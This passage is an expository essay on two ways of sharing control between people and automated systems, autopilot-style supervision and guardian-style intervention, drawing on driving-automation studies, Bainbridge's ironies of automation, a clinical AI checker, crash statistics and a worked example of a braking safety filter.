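# Autopilot and guardian angel: two ways of sharing control between people and AI, and what each must know about the other

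## The two arrangements and the terms needed to compare them

A person and a machine can share a task in two opposite ways. In the *autopilot arrangement* the machine performs the task and a person supervises, able to take over. In the *guardian arrangement* a person performs the task and the machine supervises, stepping in only to prevent harm. Both are older than modern AI. A plane took off, flew and landed automatically in 1947, and anti-lock brakes have for decades kept wheels from locking when drivers brake too hard. AI systems that write software now fit the first arrangement, and those that check a clinician's decisions fit the second.

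In the autopilot arrangement, a car with partial automation steers, brakes and accelerates on its own while the driver watches the road. According to a chart in SAE Update (2022), a magazine of the engineering society whose definitions the car industry uses, the driver must supervise constantly and steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it. Automatic emergency braking is an example of the guardian angel arrangement. The driver does all the driving while sensors track the gap ahead, and the system brakes only when a crash is very near, so on most trips it never intervenes. How near depends on the system, but de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, give 0.8 seconds before impact as an example.

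Both arrangements also exist outside driving. A programmer can ask a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs programs) to fix a bug, then review the change. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) calls the user of a coding agent such as Devin an "approver", whom the agent involves only when it fails, reaches a risky step or needs permission.

AI Consult, a checker that the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health built into its electronic records, is an example of the guardian version. The clinician examines, diagnoses and prescribes. Each time the clinician leaves a key field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, a language model reads the record and returns a colour (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Green shows a tick. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician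 must read and acknowledge before going on, though the decision stays with the clinician. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer in Nairobi says the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

Korom and colleagues found that, across 39,849 visits, clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. A later randomised trial with more than 9,600 patients also found better decisions but no significant change in short-term patient outcomes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. A guardian can evidently improve decisions without measurably improving their outcomes, at least in the short term.

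### Chauffeurs and guardian angels

Gill Pratt, chief executive of the Toyota Research Institute, distinguished three kinds of autonomy in an April 2016 keynote (Pratt, 2016, *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt Delivers Keynote at 2016 GPU Technology Conference*). In *series autonomy*, a commander gives an order, a subordinate carries it out, and the commander looks at the result before giving the next order. Pratt's example is a parent teaching a child golf by telling the child where to hit the ball. In *interleaved autonomy*, the two take turns being in control, like a pilot and co-pilot who announce each change. In *parallel autonomy*, both act at once, as when the parent and child hold the club and swing together. Their forces add up, and the parent pushes less as the child learns.

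In a car, series autonomy acts as a chauffeur and parallel autonomy as a guardian angel. The autopilot arrangement doesn't exactly match any of Pratt's three kinds. A perfect chauffeur needs no supervision, but an imperfect one sometimes meets a situation it can't handle and hands control to a passenger at short notice. Pratt called it the handoff problem when the passenger isn't ready to take over in time.

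Pratt began his case for the guardian with the distance people drive. Toyota had roughly 100 million cars on the road, each covering about 10,000 miles a year, for a total of a trillion miles a year. The best test fleets of the time had driven millions. Pratt argued that until a chauffeur can handle all of those miles, it does nothing for the 1.2 million people who die in crashes each year. A guardian acts only when an accident is imminent, which he put at far less than 1% of the time for a normal driver. It can therefore save lives before it is perfect, as anti-lock brakes and stability control already had. The right standard for it is "do no harm". Anti-lock brakes meet that standard because they are guaranteed not to make matters worse, even though they can't guarantee that a driver will avoid a crash. And because the person is driving all along, they never have to take over suddenly.

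The point about timing holds up better than the point about the standard. "Do no harm" is harder to meet than it sounds, because a guardian has to meet it on every mile, including the great majority where it should do nothing. At Toyota's scale, one needless hard stop per million miles would mean a million a year. Pratt also said that a chauffeur must wait until it works perfectly, unless its route is tightly constrained. That exception turned out to matter, because by 2022, as de Winter and colleagues note, Waymo was running cars without drivers in the less congested parts of some major cities.

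Pratt conceded that a guardian, however much it improves, can't help a person who is unable to drive, because there is no driving for it to correct. That person needs a chauffeur, and Toyota meant to build both.

He had one piece of evidence that help in parallel can leave a person feeling in charge. At DARPA, the US defence research agency, he had overseen work with a woman paralysed in all four limbs who moved a robotic arm through electrodes in her brain. The signal had decayed over the years, and she could not put a cube in a box on her own. When software inferred from her attempts what she was trying to do and nudged the arm that way, she succeeded every time, and she couldn't tell when the help was on. This was a single patient, and the software helped her perform the task, which is more than a guardian in the strict sense does.

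### Sharing and trading control

Pratt counts both an emergency brake and a parent's hands on a golf club as parallel autonomy, but an older distinction separates them. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, wrote that a human and a computer are *sharing* control when they work on the same task at the same time, and *trading* control when they work on it at different times.

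Later researchers narrowed the meaning of "shared control". De Winter and colleagues use a definition that covers only tasks that either party could, in the right conditions, perform alone, and that requires both to contribute to the action. This excludes warnings and decision aids, because the person still decides and acts alone. It also excludes the computers that stabilise some military aircraft, because no pilot could do that job by hand.

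In a driving simulator study, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), people steered under haptic shared control and under traded control. In *haptic shared control*, both parties push on one physical control and feel each other's force, so the driver and the motor could turn the steering wheel together. Under traded control, the automation's authority dropped to zero when the driver twisted the wheel with more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque, which is a light touch. Its authority began to return only after the driver had eased off for more than a second.

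The distinction between shared and traded control does not match the distinction between guardian and autopilot. De Winter and colleagues class emergency braking as traded control triggered by the machine, and the guardian that Pratt wanted to build would likewise have seized control briefly and handed it back. A gentler guardian might share control of the steering with the driver. AI Consult neither shares nor trades control. All of these are guardians because the person does the job while the machine monitors.

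### Why one scale does not separate them

Engineers usually describe automation by its level. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines a level as the amount of control or authority the AI system has for a given task. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of AI agents, traces the history of such scales back to theirs. SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) has six levels, from no driving automation to full driving automation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* has five, named after the user's roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

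A guardian has almost no part in the task until it acts. SAE left emergency braking and stability control out of its taxonomy because they intervene only momentarily and don't change the driver's role. The chart in SAE Update puts emergency braking at Level 0, beside blind-spot warnings. A car that could take over the steering to avoid a cyclist might therefore get the same level as a car with only a warning light. SAE's choice is reasonable, since it set out to grade sustained driving. But the level doesn't show who is guarding whom, and a single car can contain both arrangements, because crash-avoidance features can accompany any level of automation.

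AI Consult doesn't fit the scale for agents any better. At the lowest level, the agent acts on the user's command, but AI Consult runs without a request. At the highest level, the user only monitors, but in the clinic the software does the monitoring.

Researchers have disagreed over levels for other reasons. The National Academies committee reports that some critics find the scales unscientific and object that they treat people and machines as interchangeable. Defenders answer that levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and help predict how automation will affect a person's workload and awareness. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, report another criticism, that levels assume a single loop of observing, deciding and acting, with the person either inside or outside it. The defenders have a good case within the autopilot arrangement, where the machine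 does more of the work at each level. The single-loop assumption is the problem for guardians, because the person and the machine each run their own loop.

*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) offers a partial fix. It separates who executes a task, who breaks it into parts, who initiates it and who may change the terms of the collaboration, then combines the answers into five levels. Keeping the answers separate is better for comparing autopilots with guardians, and four questions are enough for that comparison.

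| Question | Autopilot arrangement | Guardian arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts by default? | The machine | The person |
| Who watches? | The person | The machine |
| Who can start a transfer of control? | Either: the person takes over or the machine hands back | Usually only the machine |
| Whose command prevails in a conflict? | Usually the person's | The machine's in an emergency intervention; the person's if the machine can only warn |

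*A review and framework of control authority transitions in automated driving* (Lu and de Winter, 2015) sorts transfers of control by who starts them and who is in control afterwards. Whoever starts a transfer in order to take control is usually prepared for it, whether that is a driver who decides to take the wheel or an emergency braking system. The dangerous case is when the machine starts the transfer and the driver has to take control, ready or not, which happens only in the autopilot arrangement. Lu and de Winter are wary of the guardian's kind of transfer for a different reason. They advise against letting automation act without consent unless the person would otherwise come to harm, as when a driver has a heart attack.

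Designers could instead leave every change to the person. The few studies that compare the two approaches tend to favour letting the person set the level of automation, the National Academies committee found, but an operator may be too busy to do it. A guardian is meant for those moments. *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) compared an autopilot with a guardian in a simulator. Drivers pressed a button to take over from the autopilot, while the guardian intervened on its own when it predicted a collision. The fourth answer varies most between designs, as the last cell of the table suggests.

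### What each party has to know

Whoever watches needs *situation awareness*, which Mica Endsley's widely used model divides into three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it, and projecting what comes next. De Winter and colleagues give the example of a driver who notices that a parked sports car's front wheel is turned (perception), realises that the car might pull out (understanding) and expects to have to brake (projection). *Situational Awareness*, a summary of the model by the engineering society IEEE, notes that each level depends on the ones below it. But a reviewer of AI-written code can perceive every changed line without understanding the changes or projecting their effects. Manheim and Homewood argue that overseeing such changes in real time isn't meaningful in complex systems, because even a system's developers often don't understand what a change will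 do to it.

*Shared awareness* means that person and machine each know enough about the situation, and about the other's state and intent, to act together and correct each other. For a machine, "knowing" means having data or a model that it can act on. Pratt saw this work in DARPA's robotics competition, where the organisers cut the link between robots and their operators for up to 30 seconds at a time. The robot had a model of what its operator would want done, the operators ran a simulation of the robot and its surroundings, and work continued through the blackouts. Lu and de Winter similarly say that whoever starts a transfer of control should know what the other party can do at that moment. An autopilot that hands back the wheel therefore has to know whether the driver is awake and looking at the road. A guardian has to tell a mistake from a deliberate choice, often with little evidence.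 AI Consult, for example, has only the written record, so it can't consider a heart murmur that a clinician hears but doesn't type in.

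## Autopilot: the machine acts and the person watches

The supervisor of an autopilot repeatedly checks the scene, compares what the machine is doing with what it should be doing, notices any mismatch, decides whether to step in, and acts. Someone who does the task by hand goes through much the same steps, but has to keep doing them because lapses quickly have consequences. A driver who stops watching the road on a bend, for example, soon leaves the lane. With a good autopilot, the supervisor can skip a step a hundred times and usually nothing happens, so they can stop supervising properly long before anyone finds out.

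### Where the loop breaks

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared manual driving with partial automation. With the automation on, drivers were more likely to look away from the road and to do unrelated things such as texting. Their mental workload did not change significantly, although the individual studies had conflicting results. Perhaps automation frees some mental capacity and drivers use it for other tasks.

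To check the machine, the supervisor needs their own idea of what it should be doing. In *Ironies of Automation*, a psychologist's much-cited paper on industrial plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) saw two obstacles. In some processes the correct values change from minute to minute, so the operator needs special training or a display that shows the current targets. A computer can also weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, so the operator can't rework its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Drivers have a simpler version of the problem. De Winter and colleagues point out that a modern car contains several automated systems, and that drivers may not know which are on. A driver who thinks the car is steering, when it is only controlling its speed, is checking it against the wrong standard.

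Automation can also hide the mismatch. A controller that compensates for a slow leak keeps the gauges steady until it can't compensate any more, and by then it may be too late for the operator to step in. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) describes a simulator study in which driving automation failed without warning. Drivers took longer to regain control, and left their lane more often, when they had been doing a visual search task on a screen near the gear shift than when they had only been reading road signs. Their eyes also moved more erratically after the failure, presumably because they were searching both the road and the dashboard for an explanation.

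People can fail to step in even when they have seen the problem. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) put 76 drivers in a Volvo that steered itself and followed another car around a Swedish test track. All of them knew they had to supervise it. Sixteen had read a short manual on the car's limits, and the other 60 had attended a training session with examples of when they would have to intervene. Reminders appeared whenever they looked away for too long. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved, revealing a stationary balloon car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the object even though they were looking at it.

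The reminders did help with the sampling step. In an earlier group of 30 drivers, who had only brief instructions and no reminders, more than a third looked away for over eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself for that group. Five of the 16 drivers with the manual hit the bag even though the car had drifted out of its lane halfway through their drive, so the crashes did not happen only because drivers had never seen the car make a mistake.

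Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, went back to the recordings and timed each driver's reactions. They compared the 46 drivers who said afterwards that they had trusted the car to handle the object (high trust) with the 26 who said they had not (low trust). The object had been briefly visible from a crest before the car in front hid it again, and both groups typically showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching it. The median low-trust driver began to steer 1.9 seconds before the object, but the median high-trust driver began only 1.1 seconds before it. All 21 crashes were in the high-trust group, and about a third of the drivers who crashed never put their hands on the wheel.

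Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not reduce crashes. Nine of the 30 drivers with this requirement crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without it.

The study has some weaknesses. The drivers rated their trust after the event, so having crashed may have affected their answers. They all worked for Volvo, and some reasoned that hitting something in a controlled test was probably not dangerous. Nobody drove the same route by hand, so we can't tell from the 28% how much worse supervising is than driving. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) makes that comparison in a simulator, using other hazards. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and with less time left before a collision, when supervising hands-off automation than when driving manually. Most of the manual drivers had acted before the hazard became urgent.

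The person must also carry out the right action, and do it well. The driver who fell asleep in the Volvo pressed the accelerator when asked to brake. Bainbridge wrote that an experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, making the output swing around the target. After a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. They then have trouble telling whether the fault or their own handling is causing the swings, and correcting the swings adds to their work when they are already dealing with the fault.

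### Vigilance, complacency and lost practice

Supervisors get worse for at least three different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

*Vigilance* falls because human attention is limited. In the 1940s and 1950s, Norman Mackworth, who studied radar operators, showed that people watching for rare signals detect fewer of them over time. Bainbridge concluded from this work that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. She called monitoring for unlikely faults "humanly impossible" and said automatic alarms should do it, which raises the question of who notices when an alarm is broken.

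Bainbridge's "impossible" is probably too strong. *Underload on the Road* (2021), a study of partially automated driving, summarizes later research as showing that most of the decline in a watcher's performance comes in the first 15 minutes, and that performance then levels off for the next 30 to 90. The watcher gets worse sooner than Bainbridge thought but is still of some use. Forcing people to stay busy is not an easy fix. Plants have long made operators log the readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

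*Complacency* means checking a usually reliable machine less than its remaining errors warrant. It depends more on how well the machine has performed than on how long the person has been watching, so a supervisor who has just had a break can be as complacent as a tired one. De Winter and colleagues cite a driving experiment in which people braked later in a takeover situation if the automation had always worked than if it had worked half the time. They also cite a study in which people supervised a simulated spacecraft's life support system with a decision aid. People who followed the aid's wrong advice more often were also less likely to have checked it against the raw sensor data.

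This is understandable, because checking takes effort and people who check a good machine almost never find a problem. They see the harm in skipping checks only when the machine fails, which may take years.

Loss of *skill and context* limits what a person can do once they have noticed the problem, and context is lost quickly. Bainbridge reported that operators of manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly takes over from automation has had no such preparation and has to act on very little information.

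Skill fades more slowly, and the evidence that automation erodes it is weaker than many people assume. De Winter and colleagues found that the evidence from automated workplaces is so far only correlational. In one simulator study, short-haul pilots flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, but the two groups also flew different types of aircraft. In a cleaner laboratory test from 1958, people learned to keep a model plane level and pointed straight ahead against disturbances, then stopped practising for up to two years. After a gap of one or two years they were worse at first, but they recovered within about 15 minutes. A supervisor who has to take over may not have that long. The US Federal Aviation Administration took the risk seriously enough to ask airlines in 2017 to encourage their pilots to fly by hand when conditions permit.

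Bainbridge was at least as worried about knowledge as about hand skills. People learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. The first supervisors of automated plants had run those plants by hand. Bainbridge expected later supervisors, without that experience, to lack the understanding that made the first generation good at the job. Operators didn't necessarily like automation. At one plant, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process back to manual.

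### When a better machine makes a worse supervisor

Bainbridge argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator with the rest, including the abnormal cases. The operator therefore takes over when something has gone wrong and the situation calls for unusual actions, which is when they need to be more skilled and less busy than average. But automation has taken away their practice, and taking over makes them busy. A more reliable machine makes this worse because the operator gets even less practice and has even less reason to watch. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

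The argument is convincing about the supervisor, but the pair doesn't necessarily get worse, because a better machine also gives the supervisor fewer failures to catch. The pair should be judged by the number of failures that get past both, which is the number of machine failures multiplied by the share the supervisor misses.

A more reliable machine can make the pair safer or less safe, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a machine fails 100 times a year and its supervisor catches 90 of the failures, so 10 get through. A new version fails only 50 times, but the supervisor has relaxed and catches half, so 25 get through. If the new version instead fails only 10 times and the supervisor still catches half, five get through. The pair becomes safer whenever the machine's failures fall by a larger factor than the supervisor's miss rate rises. Bainbridge gives good reasons to expect the miss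 rate to rise, but no way to estimate by how much.

People may also lose the benefit by using a safer machine to take more risk. De Winter and colleagues report that drivers in one simulator went faster with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, than without it. Checking the machine also takes effort. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

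Experiments show the trade-off Bainbridge described. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues covered 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant that the machine did more of the work or took on a later stage, such as choosing an action rather than only analysing information. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions and calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. More automation went with better performance while the machine worked (0.51, from 16 experiments), but worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34, from nine). Situation awareness also tended to fall (−0.29, from 11), although four of those experiments showed no effect and two showed an improvement.

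The largest drop came when the machine began to choose the action. Across the six experiments that included this change, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This suggests that people stay better prepared when they choose actions themselves than when they watch a machine choose, though six experiments are not many.

These correlations measure how consistently performance moved in one direction, not how far, so they can't settle whether a large loss in a rare breakdown outweighs a small gain the rest of the time. Most of the participants were also students. Jamieson and Skraaning think the criteria for choosing the 18 experiments were reasonable, but they doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system, because they consider the behaviour of those systems essentially unpredictable. That's a good reason not to use the correlations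 to forecast performance in a particular control room. The direction of the effect seems more reliable, since drivers in the 2026 hazard study also reacted later when the machine was doing more.

### What crash records can show

If the gains from partial automation outweighed the weaker supervision, cars with it should crash less than similar cars without it. Insurance claims show little sign of this. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024) reported that Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Adding Nissan's partial automation, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction. BMW's system didn't add a statistically significant benefit either. But the claims data don't include the type of road, so a benefit on motorways could be hidden by the many minor collisions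 in town.

Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, looked for that hidden benefit in police reports of rear-end and lane-departure crashes from 17 US states. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had lower rates of rear-end crashes, but the system may not be the reason. On motorways and similar roads, their rate was 62% lower than that of Rogues with no crash-avoidance systems, while the rate for Rogues with only warnings and emergency braking was 49% lower. The advantage also appeared on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, where drivers would seldom use the system. Its lane centring works at those speeds only when there is another vehicle to follow.

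Something else about the cars or their drivers was probably responsible. Better headlights may have helped, since Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good ones and the difference in crash rates was greatest in the dark. The drivers may also have been different. Cicchino adjusted for their age and gender, but people who pay extra for automation may differ from other drivers in ways that an insurance policy doesn't record.

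Neither the claims nor the police reports show whether the automation was on at the time of the crash. IIHS says that most drivers use it only occasionally, so any benefit or harm during those miles would be diluted by all the others. Cicchino found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, and the president of IIHS compared it to power windows and heated seats, but that doesn't show that the automation causes crashes.

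Comparisons that do separate driving with the system on from driving with it off have a different problem, because people mostly use these systems on the safest roads. According to Cicchino, US interstates had 26% of the miles driven in 2021 but only 10% of the crashes, so their crash rate per mile was about a third of the rate on all other roads. A system that did nothing would therefore appear to prevent about two-thirds of crashes if people used it only on interstates. Tesla has published crash rates with and without Autopilot, its partial automation system. Cicchino reports that when the researcher Noah Goodall adjusted these rates for the amount of freeway driving, the gap between them shrank.

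De Winter and colleagues note that carmakers reported almost 400 crashes involving automated driving technologies to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, between July 2021 and May 2022. Regulators' crash counts like this one don't include how far, or on which roads, the cars drove with the systems on, so nobody can calculate the risk of a crash from them.

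Investigations of individual crashes are better evidence of how supervision fails. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, examined one of the first deaths in a partially automated car, a Tesla that hit the side of a truck. The driver had reportedly ignored several alerts to hold the wheel, and the crash has been attributed to over-reliance on the automation. The truck driver had also failed to give way. In a later case, the poor condition of a crash attenuator, a cushion in front of a roadside barrier, contributed to the outcome. Pipkorn and colleagues note that the board's investigations found that drivers had kept their hands off the wheel for long periods.

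Some Tesla drivers interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024) described similar lapses. They said the automation had switched itself off because they weren't paying attention, in one case while listening to music or talking on the phone. Such accounts can't be used to estimate how often a lapse ends in a crash, but they leave little doubt that lapses happen outside the laboratory.

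Partial automation has spread well ahead of this evidence. More than half of the new models on sale in the US in 2023 offered it. The cars in the IIHS studies date from 2013 to 2019 and required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, so newer systems, including those that allow hands-off driving, could be safer, but they could also make drivers less attentive. The 2026 simulator study gives no reason to think people have become good at supervising them.

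### When supervision is good enough

Bainbridge thought human supervision could work for some processes, depending largely on how long they can safely be left when something goes wrong. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If the process can safely be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a manual shutdown is workable. If a failure does its damage within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. Where such a response can't be built and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she held that the plant should not be built. Between those extremes, operators can gain time by using responses they have practised repeatedly on a realistic simulator.

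Drivers on the Volvo test track had about three seconds to react to the obstacle, and few drivers have practised on a simulator. Airline pilots are in a much better position because airlines select and train them, they work in pairs, and they generally have more time. Even so, *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that reliance on the autopilot contributed to the pilot's disorientation on China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 that lost an engine in 1985. The plane fell 30,000 feet out of control.

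Reversible work is also easier to supervise because the supervisor has more time. A programmer who reviews an AI agent's code before running it can spend an hour on a suspicious line, and a mistake does no damage in the meantime. The programmer can still be complacent or fail to understand the code, but they don't have to work out what is happening in three seconds.

De Winter, in a published debate with his co-authors, makes a more general case for letting the machine drive. He argues that critics focus on the crashes automation contributes to and neglect those it prevents. Serious crashes are rare, he says, and each one is investigated, so engineers can remove the faults as they have in aviation. Some experiments have found that drivers supervising the automation were more aware of their surroundings than manual drivers, provided they had a reason to stay attentive. His co-author Petermeijer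 takes a middle position, favouring handing the whole task to the machine where the environment is structured, the driver will get plenty of notice before taking over, and the car can bring itself to safety, conditions that city streets seldom meet.

A machine can also become good enough to need no supervisor. Supervisors are worth having only if they prevent more harm than they cause by stepping in needlessly or badly. As the machine improves, there are fewer failures to catch and the supervisor catches a smaller share of them, so the benefit shrinks, but the chance that the supervisor will make things worse may not. De Winter notes that Thomas Sheridan made a similar point in 1995 about nuclear plants and high-speed trains, which keep their operators out of the control loop in critical situations because people can be slow and unreliable. Driverless taxis work on the same principle, at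 least on the routes they can handle.

Machines are hardest to supervise when they work well enough that people stop checking them but still need to be checked. Victor and colleagues concluded that a car should either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that the driver is still driving and the car is only assisting. When autopilots first arrived, some aviation specialists worried that pilots would become monitors and asked whether the computers should monitor the pilots instead.

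## Guardian angel: the person acts and the machine watches

A computer is better suited to watching than a person in at least one respect, because it can run the same check ten times a second for years without becoming less thorough. Having the machine watch therefore removes the vigilance problem, and the person stays in practice by doing the task. The hard part is now deciding whether to step in. A guardian may have only a second or two to establish that the person is about to cause harm, and it has to be right often enough that people leave it switched on.

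### How a guardian picks a command

A guardian that can act on the controls repeats a short cycle many times a second. It reads the person's command, such as the positions of the steering wheel and pedals, and predicts what would happen if the vehicle carried it out. It then checks the prediction against safety limits, such as staying on the road and hitting nothing. The guardian leaves the command unchanged if it passes, and otherwise searches for the closest safe command and applies that instead.

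This is the principle of *minimal intervention*. Written as a formula, with *p* for the person's command and *u* for the command the vehicle actually carries out, the computer must choose *u* to

minimise ‖u − p‖², subject to the safety constraints.

The bars stand for the distance between the two commands. If the person's command is safe, the smallest possible distance is zero and the guardian does nothing. This kind of algorithm is called a *safety filter*.

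Safety is a constraint in the formula, so pressing the accelerator harder can't make the computer choose an unsafe command. The driver's input only determines which of the safe commands the computer picks. "Closest" here means only closest in steering angle or acceleration. The formula doesn't include what the driver was trying to achieve, and inferring that is a separate problem.

### A braking filter in numbers

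Suppose a car is heading for a stationary obstacle. Let *d* be the distance to the obstacle, *v* the car's speed and *a* the hardest braking it can manage. The car needs v²/(2a) to stop, so its spare stopping distance is

h = d − v²/(2a).

The car can still stop as long as h is not negative. A crude filter would do nothing until h reached zero and then brake with full force. A smoother one limits how fast the spare distance may shrink:

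rate of change of h ≥ −γh,

where γ (gamma) is a positive number that the designer chooses. A large spare distance may shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and once it reaches zero it may not shrink at all.

To turn this into a limit on the driver, note that d falls by v metres every second. If the car accelerates at u, the distance it needs to stop grows at vu/a. The rate of change of h is therefore −v − vu/a, and putting that into the rule and solving for u gives

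u ≤ a(γh/v − 1).

The closest safe command is then the driver's own acceleration or this limit, whichever is lower.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with maximum braking of 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. The table gives the limit at several distances when γ is 1 per second, assuming the car is still travelling at 20 metres per second at each one.

| Distance to obstacle | Spare distance h | Highest acceleration allowed | Effect on a driver holding a steady speed |
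|---|---|---|---|
| 65 m | 40 m | +8 m/s² | None |
| 45 m | 20 m | 0 | None, but any acceleration is blocked |
| 40 m | 15 m | −2 m/s² | Gentle braking |
| 30 m | 5 m | −6 m/s² | Hard braking |
| 25 m | 0 m | −8 m/s² | Full braking |

A driver who never lifts their foot would feel no braking until 45 metres, a little over two seconds from impact. The braking would then build gradually but in practice stay below the maximum, because the car slows as it approaches and h shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

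With γ at 2, the filter would first slow this driver at 35 metres, and with γ at 0.5 it would do so at 65 metres. Slowing earlier is gentler and leaves more margin, but many drivers at 65 metres are about to brake anyway and would find the help irritating.

The filter also needs an accurate estimate of how hard the car can brake. On ice, the maximum deceleration might be 2 m/s², and the car would need 100 metres to stop. A filter still set for 8 m/s² would not intervene until the car was 45 metres from the obstacle. Even with full braking from there, the car would hit the obstacle at nearly 15 metres per second.

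### Steering and braking in traffic

The braking example has one control and a stationary obstacle. *Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles* (Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues, 2017) extended minimal intervention to a car that steers and brakes among other moving vehicles. Toyota's research institute helped fund the work.

The computer plans about nine seconds ahead, in 50 steps. Ten times a second, it reads the driver's controls, searches for the sequence of commands with the lowest penalty, and applies only the first command. Part of the penalty is the squared difference between the planned steering and acceleration and the driver's own. The rest favors smooth progress near the middle of the lane.

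The computer has no forecast of what the driver will do next, so in its plan the weight on the driver's current command falls to a tenth of its starting value within half a second. In effect, it plans to do what the driver wants now and assumes sensible driving afterwards. The guardian changes the driver's command substantially only when following it would leave no safe way to continue.

The constraints cover the edges of the road, how sharply the car may turn, and other road users. The planner represents each other vehicle as an ellipse that grows for times further in the future, because the vehicle's position gets harder to predict. A plan that stays outside every ellipse keeps the estimated probability of a collision below a chosen threshold. In one simulated merge, the planner let the car move in ahead of another vehicle when it ignored this uncertainty, but held the car back when it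 took the uncertainty into account.

The team tested the system with a real steering wheel and pedals connected to a simulated car. In 50 randomly generated left turns across traffic, they deliberately gave it commands that would have caused crashes, and the car had no collisions. When an aggressive driver tried to accelerate into the junction, the system stopped the car, waited for a gap and let the driver join the traffic. With a calm driver, the system applied commands close to the driver's own and let them wait at the junction for longer than safety required.

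Even with no crashes in fifty runs, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 6%. The planner also started with the correct positions of the car, the road and the other vehicles, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. The safety constraints protect the driver only to the extent that this information and the predictions are right.

Mathematically, a guardian can be an autopilot with an added penalty for departing from the driver's command. Schwarting and colleagues point out that their planner would drive the car on its own if they removed that penalty.

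### Why false alarms are so hard to avoid

Real sensors make mistakes, and because emergencies are rare, most alarms are false even when the error rate is very low. Suppose that 1 moment of driving in 100,000 is an emergency, and that a detector catches 95% of emergencies and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of ordinary moments. Ten million moments will include 100 emergencies, and the detector will catch 95 of them. It will also step in needlessly in about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 ordinary moments. Only 95 of its roughly 10,095 interventions, or 0.9%, will be right.

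Even if the detector caught all 100 emergencies, only about 1% of its interventions would still be correct. For half of them to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to be about a hundred times lower.

The calculation is a simplification, because one moment of driving resembles the next and a designer can require a danger to persist over several readings before the system acts. But waiting leaves less distance in which to act. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels five metres in a quarter of a second.

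Waiting does improve the evidence, since a driver who hasn't braked by the last second probably isn't going to. That helps explain why emergency braking acts so late. Its designers accept some crashes in exchange for fewer needless stops. If a system waits until 0.8 seconds before impact, as in de Winter and colleagues' example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second is 16 metres away and needs 25 metres to stop. Full braking would still end in a crash at 12 metres per second, though with 64% less kinetic energy.

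Whether being right 0.9% of the time is acceptable depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Preventing one serious crash would easily justify about 105 faint tugs on the steering wheel. A hundred emergency stops on a busy motorway might cause more harm than they prevented. In an aircraft, a needless intervention can be fatal, as it was on the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Toyota's safety envelope

False alarms can do less harm if the system starts gently. Pratt (2019), in *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES*, described how Toyota planned to do this with Guardian, which grew out of the ideas in his earlier keynote. He compared Guardian to a modern fighter jet, in which a flight computer translates the pilot's stick movements into commands for the control surfaces that keep the aircraft stable and inside a safety envelope.

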